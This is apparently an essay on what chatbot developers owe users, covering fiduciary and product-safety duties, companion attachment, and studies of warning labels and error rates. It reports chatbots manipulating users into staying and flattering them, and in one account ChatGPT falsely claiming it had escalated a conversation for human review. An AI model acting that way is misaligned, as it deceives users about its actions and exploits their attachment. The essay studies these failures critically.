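Developers can know more than users because they can compare millions of conversations, while a user sees one at a time. But they can make that comparison only by analysing the most intimate things people write, so a duty to know about harm can look like a duty to spy. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, concedes that such a duty gives the developer power over the user, and tries to limit it by looking at the developer's reasons. A company that makes conversations unreadable to protect its users has a legitimate excuse for not knowing about harm, but one that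 does so to avoid discovering harm is evading its duty. Because the design could be identical in both cases, Lange wants companies to document their decisions and let independent reviewers examine them. This helps, although a company can write a respectable reason for almost any decision.

Developers might owe users a special duty if they gain from the very thing that harms those users. Profit alone is weak grounds for such a duty, because a novelist also profits from a book that readers can't put down. Heavy use can also be a expense, since a flat-fee subscriber who chats all night costs the developer more in computing than one who asks two questions a week. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports a working paper co-written by Julian De Freitas, a psychologist, in which many companion apps answered users' goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages. Users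 stayed longer, and their activity after the goodbye sometimes rose as much as 14-fold. According to the summary listed by Harvard Business School, where De Freitas works, many of these apps have very long sessions but lose many users in the long run, so it is not clear that trying to keep people from leaving is profitable. Advertising could create another conflict of interest, and Figueroa (2026) argues for a ban on undisclosed promotion inside emotional conversations with companions.

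Lange offers a useful way to tell harmless business interests from harmful ones. A developer that trains on signs that users have actually benefited has no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes a conflict if the developer knows that the ratings mislead and keeps using them because a correction would reduce engagement. Training for retention or spending is a conflict from the start. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs up to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. On this view, that finding matters morally as well as technically, because a developer that has read it can no longer claim not to know that its ratings can mislead.

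That finding also bears on whether users can protect themselves. They can close the app, and most seem to suffer no measurable harm. But people don't avoid errors that feel like help, and they can't inspect the training that produced them. Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, call it neither fair nor effective to expect individuals to resist systems that companies engineered to encourage reliance. To relieve users of that burden, they propose strict limits, with daily usage caps, no memory of past chats and no imitation of empathy. They also admit that users may find workarounds or move to providers without safeguards, which suggests that many users don't think they need protection.

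### Contextual vulnerability

The claim that users can't protect themselves seems to fit a child, or someone in a mental-health crisis, better than a healthy adult. The law has usually made this distinction. According to *Socio Digital Vulnerability* (2023), Italy's data protection authority relied on the vulnerable status of children when it acted against the companion app Replika. Some legal scholars prefer to treat vulnerability as something that varies by context and degree, because everyone is vulnerable sometimes.

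De Freitas and the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen brought this idea to chatbots in *Disclosure, Humanizing, and Contextual Vulnerability of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), an article about whether app makers should have to disclose that a chatbot runs on generative AI. In a companion article, *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps* (2025), they name two dangers of extreme attachment. One is ambiguous loss, grief for something that has not clearly gone, such as a companion whose personality changes after an update. The other is dysfunctional dependence, which De Freitas describes in the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025) as continuing to use an app after it has harmed one's mental health. He thinks attachment exposes users to these dangers, but does not consider it a problem in itself.

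On this view, vulnerability can grow during use. Suppose an accountant with plenty of friends starts using a chatbot for spreadsheets. She talks to it while grieving a death, and a year later she would be badly hurt if it changed. A developer that relied on a sign-up questionnaire or protected only a fixed list of vulnerable groups would miss her, even though its product helped make her vulnerable.

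If everyone is vulnerable sometimes, a company could cite vulnerability to justify treating every adult as a patient. The idea is more useful when tied to signs that a company can observe, such as a user saying she can't stop using the system.

### Novels, video games and chatbots

People have long had strong feelings about fictional characters, and we don't expect novelists to look after their readers. Voinea and colleagues ask why chatbot developers should be different. They start from the philosopher Kendall Walton's account of fiction as make-believe. When children playing doctor use a cup as a stethoscope, the cup is a prop that guides what they imagine. A novel is a more elaborate prop, and readers feel something like grief for a character without believing that anyone has died.

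On this account, a user can be attached without being deluded. One of the paper's examples is Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo but did not believe he was real. She chose his temperament and told him about her life. The chatbot's text, which served as a prop, responded to her and added new details, including two other lovers.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
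|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control after release | Almost none | Some, through updates | Some control over replies, and continuing control over the product |
| Fictional world | The same for every reader | Partly fixed | Different for each user |
| User's part | Interprets the story | Acts within the rules | Helps to write the story |
| Shape of the experience | Separate sittings | Separate or continuous | Available at any hour |

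Voinea and colleagues argue that chatbot developers' responsibility depends more on their control after release than on their control over the story, which is weaker than a novelist's. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported a rise in suicides among young men. Goethe could not see who was reading the book or change the copies they held. Riot Games, by contrast, looked for patterns of abuse among players of League of Legends and built automatic systems to intervene. A chatbot developer can monitor individual conversations as they happen and alter the product within days. The argument rests on what a company is able to do, so it still applies to a company that chooses not to monitor conversations.

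The paper also argues that the design of chatbots blurs the line between fiction and real life. A book has covers and chapters, and a game has loading screens, so people know when they enter and leave the story. A chatbot's messages arrive in a window much like the one where a user chats with friends, and the chatbot may tell him how much it missed him yesterday. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction. They presume that companies make it leaky for commercial reasons, which is plausible, but they do not demonstrate it.

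The comparison with make-believe explains attachment better than it explains overreliance on chatbots for facts. A lawyer who cites a court case that a chatbot invented thinks he is using a reference work, so an encyclopaedia or an adviser is a closer comparison. Even attached users may come to believe what they at first only pretended, since people in the British trial became more inclined to think AI systems are conscious after a month with a warm chatbot.

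Voinea and colleagues ask companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but they don't expect companies to prevent all of it. They add that if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts, a company may have to restrict or withdraw its chatbot.

### Three models of the duty

Suppose a company sells a chatbot for $20 a month. The chatbot has a warm personality and remembers past conversations, and the company tunes it using users' ratings and how often they return. A recently divorced man talks to it for two hours a night, mostly about his ex-wife and occasionally about his blood-pressure pills. The company's duties to him depend on what kind of business it should resemble.

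A company acting as an honest seller would tell the user that the chatbot is software, that it makes mistakes, and that the company earns more if he keeps subscribing, and then let him choose. This respects his judgement and costs little, but it may not help much. He already knows that he is talking to a machine, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* points out that disclosure rules may not apply once that is obvious. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief on AI agents that shop and book for people, adds that disclosure only works for consumers who have the time and skill to assess it and an alternative to switch to.

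Being honest with users can also require more than a notice. Lange argues that if a chatbot expresses a lasting commitment that the company has not made, the company misrepresents the relationship through the product's behaviour, regardless of its terms of service. An honest company that accepted this argument would have to change the chatbot's character as well as those terms.

The maker of a safe product removes foreseeable harms from the design where it reasonably can, and warns about the rest. Gordon-Tapiero, in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, proposes applying products-liability law, which covers injuries from defective goods, to companion chatbots. To protect the divorced man, the company would test whether the chatbot gives safe answers about his pills, recognises a crisis and avoids feeding his preoccupation with his ex-wife. Such tests can expose simple failures. De Freitas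 describes an app that screened messages for the word "suicide" but was unprepared for "I want to cut myself". The company might also tone down the chatbot's personality. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* argues that every chatbot could be less human-like by default without necessarily becoming less useful.

But a safety engineer has nothing to fix if two hours a night leave the man no worse off on any measure, even if the company is using tricks to keep him. In *The Law of Attachment*, the Columbia University legal scholar Clare Huntington argues that product law must account for the continuing emotional relationship. She would adapt principles from family law, which protects people from abuse in relationships that combine intimacy with unequal power.

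A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, holds power over another person's affairs and must use it in that person's interest. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* quotes a 1928 judgment in which the American judge Benjamin Cardozo held trustees to "something stricter than the morals of the market place". Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2016 that online companies should be "information fiduciaries" for the people whose data they hold. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a related duty of loyalty in privacy law, which would forbid companies from designing products or using data against the interests of the people who trust them.

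Lange extends the idea to AI assistants and derives four duties for developers. Loyalty forbids developers from putting their own interests above the user's. Care requires them to make competent, informed decisions, and candour requires them to tell users what they need to know. Good faith limits them to purposes that fit the relationship the user entered.

A fiduciary can breach loyalty without hurting anyone. A trustee who puts trust money into her own venture has done wrong even if the venture succeeds. The company that tunes its chatbot to increase return visits would therefore be in breach even if the divorced man were thriving. It would have to remove the conflict or, if it couldn't, keep the conflict from influencing its decisions, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who shape training. If neither worked, it would have to stop the conflicted activity.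 Lange thinks a company might have to take this last step, because it is hard with current training methods to separate engagement from the qualities that make an assistant helpful.

| Situation | Honest seller | Maker of a safe product | Fiduciary |
|---|---|---|---|
| He signs up | Explains errors, prices and incentives | Also sets a cautious default personality | Also removes or contains its own conflicts of interest |
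| He says goodnight | Doesn't fake sadness | Removes replies that foreseeably cause distress | Doesn't use the moment to keep him online |
| He asks whether his ex-wife is lying | Says that the chatbot can't know | Tests for and reduces answers that feed suspicion | Serves his interest even if he would rate agreement higher |
| His use doubles | Shows him his hours if he asks | Looks for signs of harm | Looks for harm and checks whether its own design caused the rise |

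Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, using Facebook as their example. In a summary of the essay, they point out that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests will often differ from users'. They add that Facebook provides access to a network rather than professional judgement, and that users can hardly consent to a relationship they don't understand. Surveys suggested that over two-thirds of users did not know that Facebook collected data to classify their interests.

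The point about professional judgement is weaker against a chatbot, because it gives the divorced man individual advice about his marriage and his pills. The conflict with shareholders remains. His subscription makes him a paying customer, unlike Facebook's users, but advertising would bring back the problem Facebook had. On consent, Lange replies that the duty depends on the reliance a company has invited, not on the terms a user accepted. Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary label would displace stronger reforms, so Lange limits the proposal to extended use of assistants and presents it as an addition to regulation. Marks observes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the older fiduciary idea shaped academic debate but never took hold in law.

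Lange's argument is weakest where it turns a seller into a fiduciary. Lange finds an implied promise in the design, because an assistant that seems attentive and concerned invites people to rely on the company behind it. But a friendly shop assistant also seems concerned, and doesn't owe customers what a lawyer owes clients. Lange answers that the promise is stronger when a product is built for support or advice, invites people to confide and is meant for long use. By that test a general-purpose assistant can qualify after some months of use, so the duty would cover much of the market. The test does have the advantage that developers can reduce what they owe by offering a plain tool that keeps no memory and professes no affection, since such a tool gives users no reason to think that someone is looking after them.

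For most users, the safe-product model would account for most of what developers owe, and it relies on the fewest disputed assumptions. The fiduciary model adds a reason to object to a design that sets the developer's interests against the user's, even before anyone can prove harm. This is useful while the longest careful trials last about a month.

### A careful professional and a man who wants praise

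The models lead to different conclusions when the user is not an obvious victim. Suppose a lawyer has a chatbot review 1,000 contracts and it gets 995 right. If each check takes her six minutes, she will spend 100 hours finding five errors, or 20 hours per error. She could reasonably stop checking. Her trust is well calibrated, and she is better able than most users to protect herself. But as Stanford Law School notes in discussing chatbots that work well, greater trust increases the damage from any failure that nobody tested for.

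Here the harm is to her clients. An honest seller would tell her the error rate and which contracts cause most of the errors, so she could check those. The maker of a safe product would also consider the clients, as a car maker considers pedestrians. The fiduciary model handles this case worst, because Lange's duties are owed to the user, whose interest in saving 100 hours may conflict with her client's interest in a sound contract. She is still her client's fiduciary and can't pass that duty to the software.

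A man might ask his chatbot to praise whatever he writes. If he wants cheering up after a rejection, he is no more deceived than someone who asks a friend for a pep talk. The problem arises if he later treats the praise as evidence that his writing is good and quits his job to live off his novel. An honest seller could remind him that the praise is automatic, but Lange expects such warnings to fail because people forget them or assume that this compliment is an exception. A maker of safe products might let the chatbot flatter a poem but not a business plan.

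Fiduciary duties could restrict both flattery and attempts to correct it. Lange holds that flattery itself breaches candour, but also that a developer breaches good faith if it overrides users' instructions to make its assistant push back more often for their own good. This holds even if the developer announces the change, gives its reasons and expects to lose business. Lange compares such a developer to a trustee who invests competently but lets her own ideology guide her. One way to avoid both breaches is to let users choose the tone but not the facts. The chatbot could be as kind about a user's novel as he likes, so long as it doesn't tell him that publishers will want it.

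### May adults choose such bonds?

The hardest case is a lonely adult who knows he is talking to a machine and prefers it to people. Such people exist. Voinea and colleagues quote a woman who compares her chatbot relationship to reading romance novels, and Ayrin said of Leo that "the effects that he has on my life are real". These users learn nothing new from a notice that the chatbot is a machine, and the British trial found no harm, on average, for safety engineers to fix.

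Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, and the objection to it is strong here. Free societies let adults live alone, marry badly, enter monasteries and spend their evenings in online games. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *AI Companions and the Law* thinks it is good on the whole that governments no longer tell people whom or how to love. People who urge the lonely man to make human friends may be comparing his chatbot with company he can't get. De Freitas reports that short daily sessions with an AI companion reduce loneliness at least temporarily, and some researchers at the 2025 workshop wanted users to remain free to choose an emotionally responsive system. A company also can't easily judge how he should live, because it sees only what he types.

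Many of the proposed duties restrict the company and leave the user free. If a developer stops its chatbot from pleading with the user to stay, he can still talk to it all night. The same Tech Policy Press speaker argues that companies have every incentive to supply these products and that the products won't become safe by themselves. These points do not justify the daily caps and the bans on memory or simulated empathy that Dignum and colleagues propose, because those would take away what the user chose.

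A deeper reply is that the preference may not be his own. Lange warns that a system trained for engagement can shift what users want towards what it can easily supply, and participants in the British trial with poorer social lives ended up wanting more AI companionship. But spouses and churches also shape what people want, and we don't usually discount a preference for that reason. It seems fairer to ask whether he would still endorse the bond if he knew how the company had cultivated it. He might not mind that engineers made the chatbot kind, but feel cheated if he learned that they made it sound hurt so that he would renew.

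John Stuart Mill thought that pulling a man back from an unsafe bridge when there was no time to warn him did not really violate his liberty, since the man does not want to fall into the river. Where the danger is uncertain, Mill would warn him and let him decide. By that standard, a developer may check that the lonely man understands what he is doing, but may not keep interrupting him because it dislikes his answer. The developer can't avoid influencing him, because the warmth he enjoys helps make leaving hard and someone has to set its default level, but letting him adjust that level leaves more of the decision with him. Emotional dependence changes the case, because a man who has repeatedly tried to stop and failed is no longer exercising the choice that the objection is meant to protect. If he asks to be locked out at midnight, the company respects his freedom by locking him out.

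## Telling users that they are talking to a machine that makes mistakes

An honest seller's first duty is to tell users what they are dealing with. The simplest way is a general notice, whose wording stays the same whatever the chatbot writes, unlike a confidence rating attached to one answer. Such a notice can disclose four things.

| What the notice discloses | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
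| The user is talking to AI | "This chatbot is AI, not human" | The user doesn't mistake it for a person or, lawmakers hope, grow too attached |
| It makes errors | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" | The user checks before acting |
| How it tends to behave | "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" | The user gives less weight to its agreement |
| What the company gains | "We earn more if you keep subscribing" (an invented example) | The user doesn't credit the company with more goodwill than it has |

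Each notice addresses a different false belief, and correcting one can leave the others in place. Telling users that they are talking to a machine addresses the concern in Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023) about companies building "counterfeit humans". It would not have helped the lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings, because they knew they were using software. Similarly, a user who knows that a chatbot gets dates wrong may still take its praise for an honest opinion.

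Honesty can require a notice even if it changes nobody's behavior. A shop should tell buyers that a phone is reconditioned, even if they don't mind. But companies and lawmakers also rely on notices to protect people, and researchers can test whether the notices protect them.

### Three banners and a flattering chatbot

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people each had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. Each had been in a dispute like one of four the researchers described, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in someone else's business. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and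 not to bring up steps such as apologising unless the user asked about them.

About a quarter of the participants saw no banner. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout. The mildest read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second said the chatbot was AI and might agree with users even when they were wrong. The third also said that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and wellbeing. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and how much they had been in the right. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

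The researchers report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The largest effect in the experiment was 0.18. With a difference of that size, a random person from the less trusting group would report less trust than a random person from the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were the same.

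| Change compared with no banner (d) | AI, not human | May agree when you are wrong | Same, plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its morals | Not detectable | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Not detectable | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not detectable | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not detectable | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (n.s.) | −0.08 (n.s.) | −0.09 (n.s.) |
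| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 (n.s.) | +0.06 (n.s.) | −0.01 (n.s.) |

Here "n.s." marks a difference that chance could easily explain. The mildest banner had no measurable effect. The two stronger banners made people slightly more wary of the chatbot, but did not reliably make them doubt their own conduct or want to make amends. No banner made people feel less understood or cared for.

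Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three explanations, none of which they tested. The first is that a warning affects a user's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making the user feel understood. They cite earlier research in which flattery changed people's behaviour even when they recognised it as insincere. The second is that people accept that flattery sways others but don't think it sways them. The third is that a warning makes users think they now understand the system, and so makes them readier to rely on it. The first fits the data best, since the banners didn't change how understood users felt. If the third were the only cause, warned users should have followed the chatbot more, and there was no sign that they did.

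The paper's title is firmer than its results justify, though. The researchers had decided in advance to count a banner as ineffective on these last two outcomes only if the data ruled out a helpful effect of 0.15 or more. The longest banner meets that test for willingness to repair the conflict. But for people's belief that they were in the right, the margins of error for the two stronger banners allow a helpful effect of 0.19 or 0.20. The estimates, −0.08 and −0.09, are also close to the −0.11 for objectivity, which the researchers count as a real change. So the banners may have weakened the flattery's influence about as slightly as they lowered opinions of the chatbot. The experiment also can't show how much the flattery influenced people to begin with, because everyone in it talked to a flattering chatbot.

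This gives little reason to expect a banner to protect users much, and almost no reason to expect protection from the banner that only identifies the chatbot as AI. The participants were in an online study and presumably already knew they were talking to an AI.

### Warnings about mistakes

A warning about factual errors might do better, because users can look up a fact more easily than they can judge their own behaviour. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, labelled as ChatGPT's, that explained why the other diagnosis was correct, and they could change their answer. Half saw a prominent warning with the feedback: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

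Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The warning might have made little difference because these students were already reluctant to switch. In earlier research on advice, people moved about 30% of the way towards an adviser's view on average, twice as far as in this trial. The margin of error is also wide enough that the warning could have more than halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, so the trial measured how often students deferred to ChatGPT, not how often they accepted something false. The warning may have made students more careful in another way. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, though this difference could also be due to chance.

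*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people using AI for practical tasks, such as choosing a car or looking up a symptom. It found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures researchers have tried. In one experiment, discrediting AI as a source made people trust it less in general, but the false claims it had generated influenced them just as much. In another, with 400 people, a standing disclaimer and two other measures reduced overreliance in some conditions, but generally did not help people rely on the advice when they should and ignore it when they shouldn't.

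Blanchard and colleagues also point out that the company posting the disclaimer usually advertises the product too. An advertisement that calls an assistant reliable gives users a reason not to check its answers, and a one-line disclaimer then has to counteract that.

### Lessons in how chatbots work

A longer explanation might work where a single line fails. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts about ChatGPT. The short text gave general information. The long one, which students read in about four minutes, also explained how the program predicts text, showed screenshots of its errors and gave tips for using it well. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT,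 and half of the recommendations were wrong.

| | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The drop in the first row could be due to chance, but the rise in the second probably isn't. Over eight puzzles, students made an average of 3.0 wrong decisions about whether to follow ChatGPT after reading the short text and 3.4 after reading the long one.

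General suspicion does more harm as a chatbot gets better. If these students had kept the same habits with a chatbot that was right 80 times in 100, those who read the short text would have made about 26 wrong decisions, and those who read the long one about 39. Nearly all of the extra mistakes would have come from rejecting correct answers. Real students would probably adapt to a better chatbot, and 36 people are too few to settle much. But TRR 318, a German research centre, reports a similar pattern from two experiments in which people classified images with an AI's help. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

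Practice seems to help more than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school where pupils aged 13 to 15 wrote questions for a chatbot, judged its answers and tried again when the answers fell short. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question to ask it for each problem but, without telling the pupils, left something important out of half of these questions.

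Pupils who took the workshop used the poor questions 52% of the time, against 67% for the others. When they used one, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, against 28%. Both groups used the good questions about equally often, so the workshop doesn't seem to have made pupils suspicious of everything. The workshop pupils also judged the answers more accurately and scored slightly higher. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individual pupils at random. They also had to drop 27 pupils who took the workshop but missed the test, and nobody knows whether the new habits lasted.

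A chatbot's errors can mislead even people with long training. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors reasoned significantly worse about the cases than those who received suggestions without them. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. A developer can hardly require even two hours of training before a first chat. It could build some practice into the product, for example by letting new users try to find the error in a sample answer, but this might not work as well as a teacher.

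### One notice for very different error rates

Better wording can't fix another problem with general warnings. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put common voter questions to seven AI products. Its founder, Gardner (2026), reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9%, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer out of three, Copilot in one out of four and ChatGPT in one out of ten.

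The warning "This chatbot can make mistakes" is equally true of all three chatbots. But if errors are independent, someone who asks three questions about voting has about a 73% chance of getting three good answers from ChatGPT and a 30% chance from Claude. A user who guessed the average error rate would trust Claude too much on this subject and ChatGPT too little.

McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the ordinary website. Anthropic had found in its own tests that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of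 questions about the midterms, but a chatbot can still give last year's deadline after searching.

Displaying a single error rate for each product would also mislead users, because results vary with the questions, the language and who does the counting. Across all the election questions in the study, including those about candidates, only 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error. The products gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a separate test of English questions, found that 29% of answers were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated and that 12% could have seriously misled a voter. Any of these figures may be out of date as soon as a developer updates its model.

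A model's score when tested alone may also have little to do with how well people do when they use it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The models, now old, identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when researchers tested them on their own. People using those models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using whatever they normally would. A notice advertising the models' 95% accuracy would have badly misled users about how well they could expect to do.

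Notices that state where a system tends to fail look more useful. In an experiment across three kinds of task, people who read descriptions of an AI's typical failures caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately. Such a description is easy to write for questions about voting. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, postal voting rules and polling places differ by state, county and precinct, and change with each election. A chatbot could include that explanation with its answer and link to the local election office. The user would then know what to doubt and where to check it, and could still trust the chatbot with other tasks, such as correcting spelling.

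Developers can't write a notice for every subject, but they can start with the ones where errors are common or serious. In their 2025 paper on overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues propose plain summaries of how a model is likely to perform, since a score of 85% on a technical test means little to most people.

### Reminding people that it isn't human

Some US states now require companion chatbots to repeat during long conversations that they are not human. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, says these laws are based on the idea that people will be less likely to become too dependent on a chatbot if they are repeatedly reminded that it is not human.

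There are other reasons to give users reminders. What a user understands on the first day may not last, as the British trial's finding about belief in AI consciousness suggests. An AI companion may also tell users every evening that it loves them or missed them, and a notice at sign-up does little to counter that. Children may need to be told more than once.

Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, had a permanent notice in small text that read "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* (Subramanian, 2026) recounts the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of the characters. According to his mother's lawsuit, the character told him that she loved him, and the notice was on display at the time. We can't tell from this case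 what a better notice would have done. But this one was the same whether a character was joking or declaring love, and it included no advice on what a boy in distress could do or whom he could turn to.

Subramanian, a product designer, expects repeated notices to cause "banner blindness", in which people stop seeing a message that is always there. A waiver at a children's play area worked better because it gave the parent one clear job, to watch the child. On this view, when a child mentions self-harm, the product should help the child reach a crisis service or a trusted adult, and saying that it is only an AI is not enough.

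In February 2026 Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, went further and argued that reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their article, which is an opinion paper, not a trial. They start from studies in which people with strong attachments to chatbots already knew that the chatbots weren't human. That knowledge may even encourage attachment, because people confide in something they believe won't judge them or gossip, and confiding brings people closer. Reminders may also hurt users who take comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't a person, and someone who feels that nobody else supports her may feel lonelier each time the message appears. They fear that, in the worst case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join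 the chatbot in its own reality, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message.

The claim about confiding is the weaker part of this argument, because a reminder gives users no new reason to confide in the chatbot if they already know it isn't human. The claim about distress doesn't have this problem, since people can know a sad fact and still suffer when reminded of it.

In the banner experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the mildest banner was in effect a constant reminder, and people who saw it felt as understood and cared for as people who saw no banner. This is slight evidence that reminders don't loosen a bond, and it doesn't support the fear that they make a chatbot less comforting. But each participant had only one conversation, about a quarrel, and the researchers did not measure distress. Isolated people who have talked to a companion chatbot for many months might react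 differently. Campos-Castillo and Laestadius want research on how to word reminders and when to send or pause them. A company with thousands of long-term users could randomly vary the wording and timing, with safeguards for people in crisis.

Developers have better grounds for some reminders than for others. A chatbot should answer truthfully whenever a user sincerely asks whether it is a person, and correct a user who writes as though it were one. A timed reminder that interrupts a grieving widow who already knows she is talking to a machine is less informative and more likely to hurt her.

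### Accurate self-description

A banner warning that a chatbot makes mistakes is unlikely to work if the chatbot contradicts it. For nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a user named Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later went through more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened when Brooks realised that none of it was true and told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know.

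ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for OpenAI to review. When Brooks asked whether that was true, ChatGPT assured him that his distress had set off an automatic alert and that it had also raised one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it told him the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident. In fact, ChatGPT had no way to request a human review and could not see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. OpenAI confirmed this to Adler.

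A line about mistakes at the bottom of the screen would not have helped Brooks much. He was already suspicious and he checked, but he could only check with ChatGPT. A voter can look up a deadline elsewhere, but a user has no independent record of what a chatbot has done outside the conversation. Unlike a wrong date, the error also left him with no reason to contact the company himself for as long as he believed it. When he eventually did, OpenAI's support staff first explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. After he protested, they sent a standard message about why users should approach ChatGPT critically, which was no use to him by then.

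Developers should also make sure that a chatbot describes its own abilities accurately. This is one of the easier disclosures to get right. A chatbot that falsely promises to file a report is probably making a plausible guess, as it does when it makes up someone's birthday. A developer can't supply everyone's birthday, but it does know what its own product can do. Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features, testing regularly whether it describes itself honestly, and writing that honesty into the principles that govern its behaviour. Developers can test claims about actions exactly, by comparing what the chatbot says it did with the log of what it did. When an operator builds its own app on someone else's model, the operator has to supply the list of features, since the model developer may not know which tools the app includes.

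The same method would suit a notice about what the company gains from its users, which is the notice companies have the least incentive to write. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test such a banner, and users would probably stop noticing a permanent line about revenue, as they would any other. But users sometimes ask a companion chatbot why it wants them to stay, or whether it would mind if they cancelled. The company knows the honest answer, including whether it trained the chatbot to bring people back, and can make sure the chatbot gives it.

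## Showing how sure the system is of a particular answer

A general notice casts the same doubt on every answer, whereas signals on individual answers can show the user which ones to check. Suppose again that a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, this time to a user who would otherwise accept them all. If a blanket warning makes her reject one answer in ten, and she can't tell right from wrong, she will on average reject 2 wrong answers and 8 right ones. If the chatbot instead flags its least certain answers, 15 of them wrong and 8 right, and she rejects whatever it flags, she will reject 13 more wrong answers and no more right ones.

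| | Errors stopped | Good answers lost | Mistakes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Blanket warning | 2 | 8 | 26 |
| Flags on particular answers | 15 | 8 | 13 |

The blanket warning leaves her with more mistakes than no warning, while the flags remove about a third of them. She can do better by looking up the flagged answers instead of rejecting them, since she would find 15 errors in 23 searches and keep all the good answers. But most of the flagged answers have to be wrong, and she has to heed the flags.

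### Ways to signal doubt

A chatbot can hedge in words ("I think it was 1987"), state a percentage, highlight the doubtful passages, link to sources or decline to answer. Declining keeps the user from deciding whether to rely on the answer. If the chatbot withheld all 23 flagged answers, 72 of the remaining 77 would be right, or about 94%, but the user would never see the 8 withheld answers that were correct. A link gives the user a way to check the answer but no estimate of how likely it is to be right.

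The other signals need such an estimate. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe three common ways to get one:

- **Word probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next. A date that got 30% is shakier than one that got 99%. However, a word can also score low because several synonyms would have fitted.
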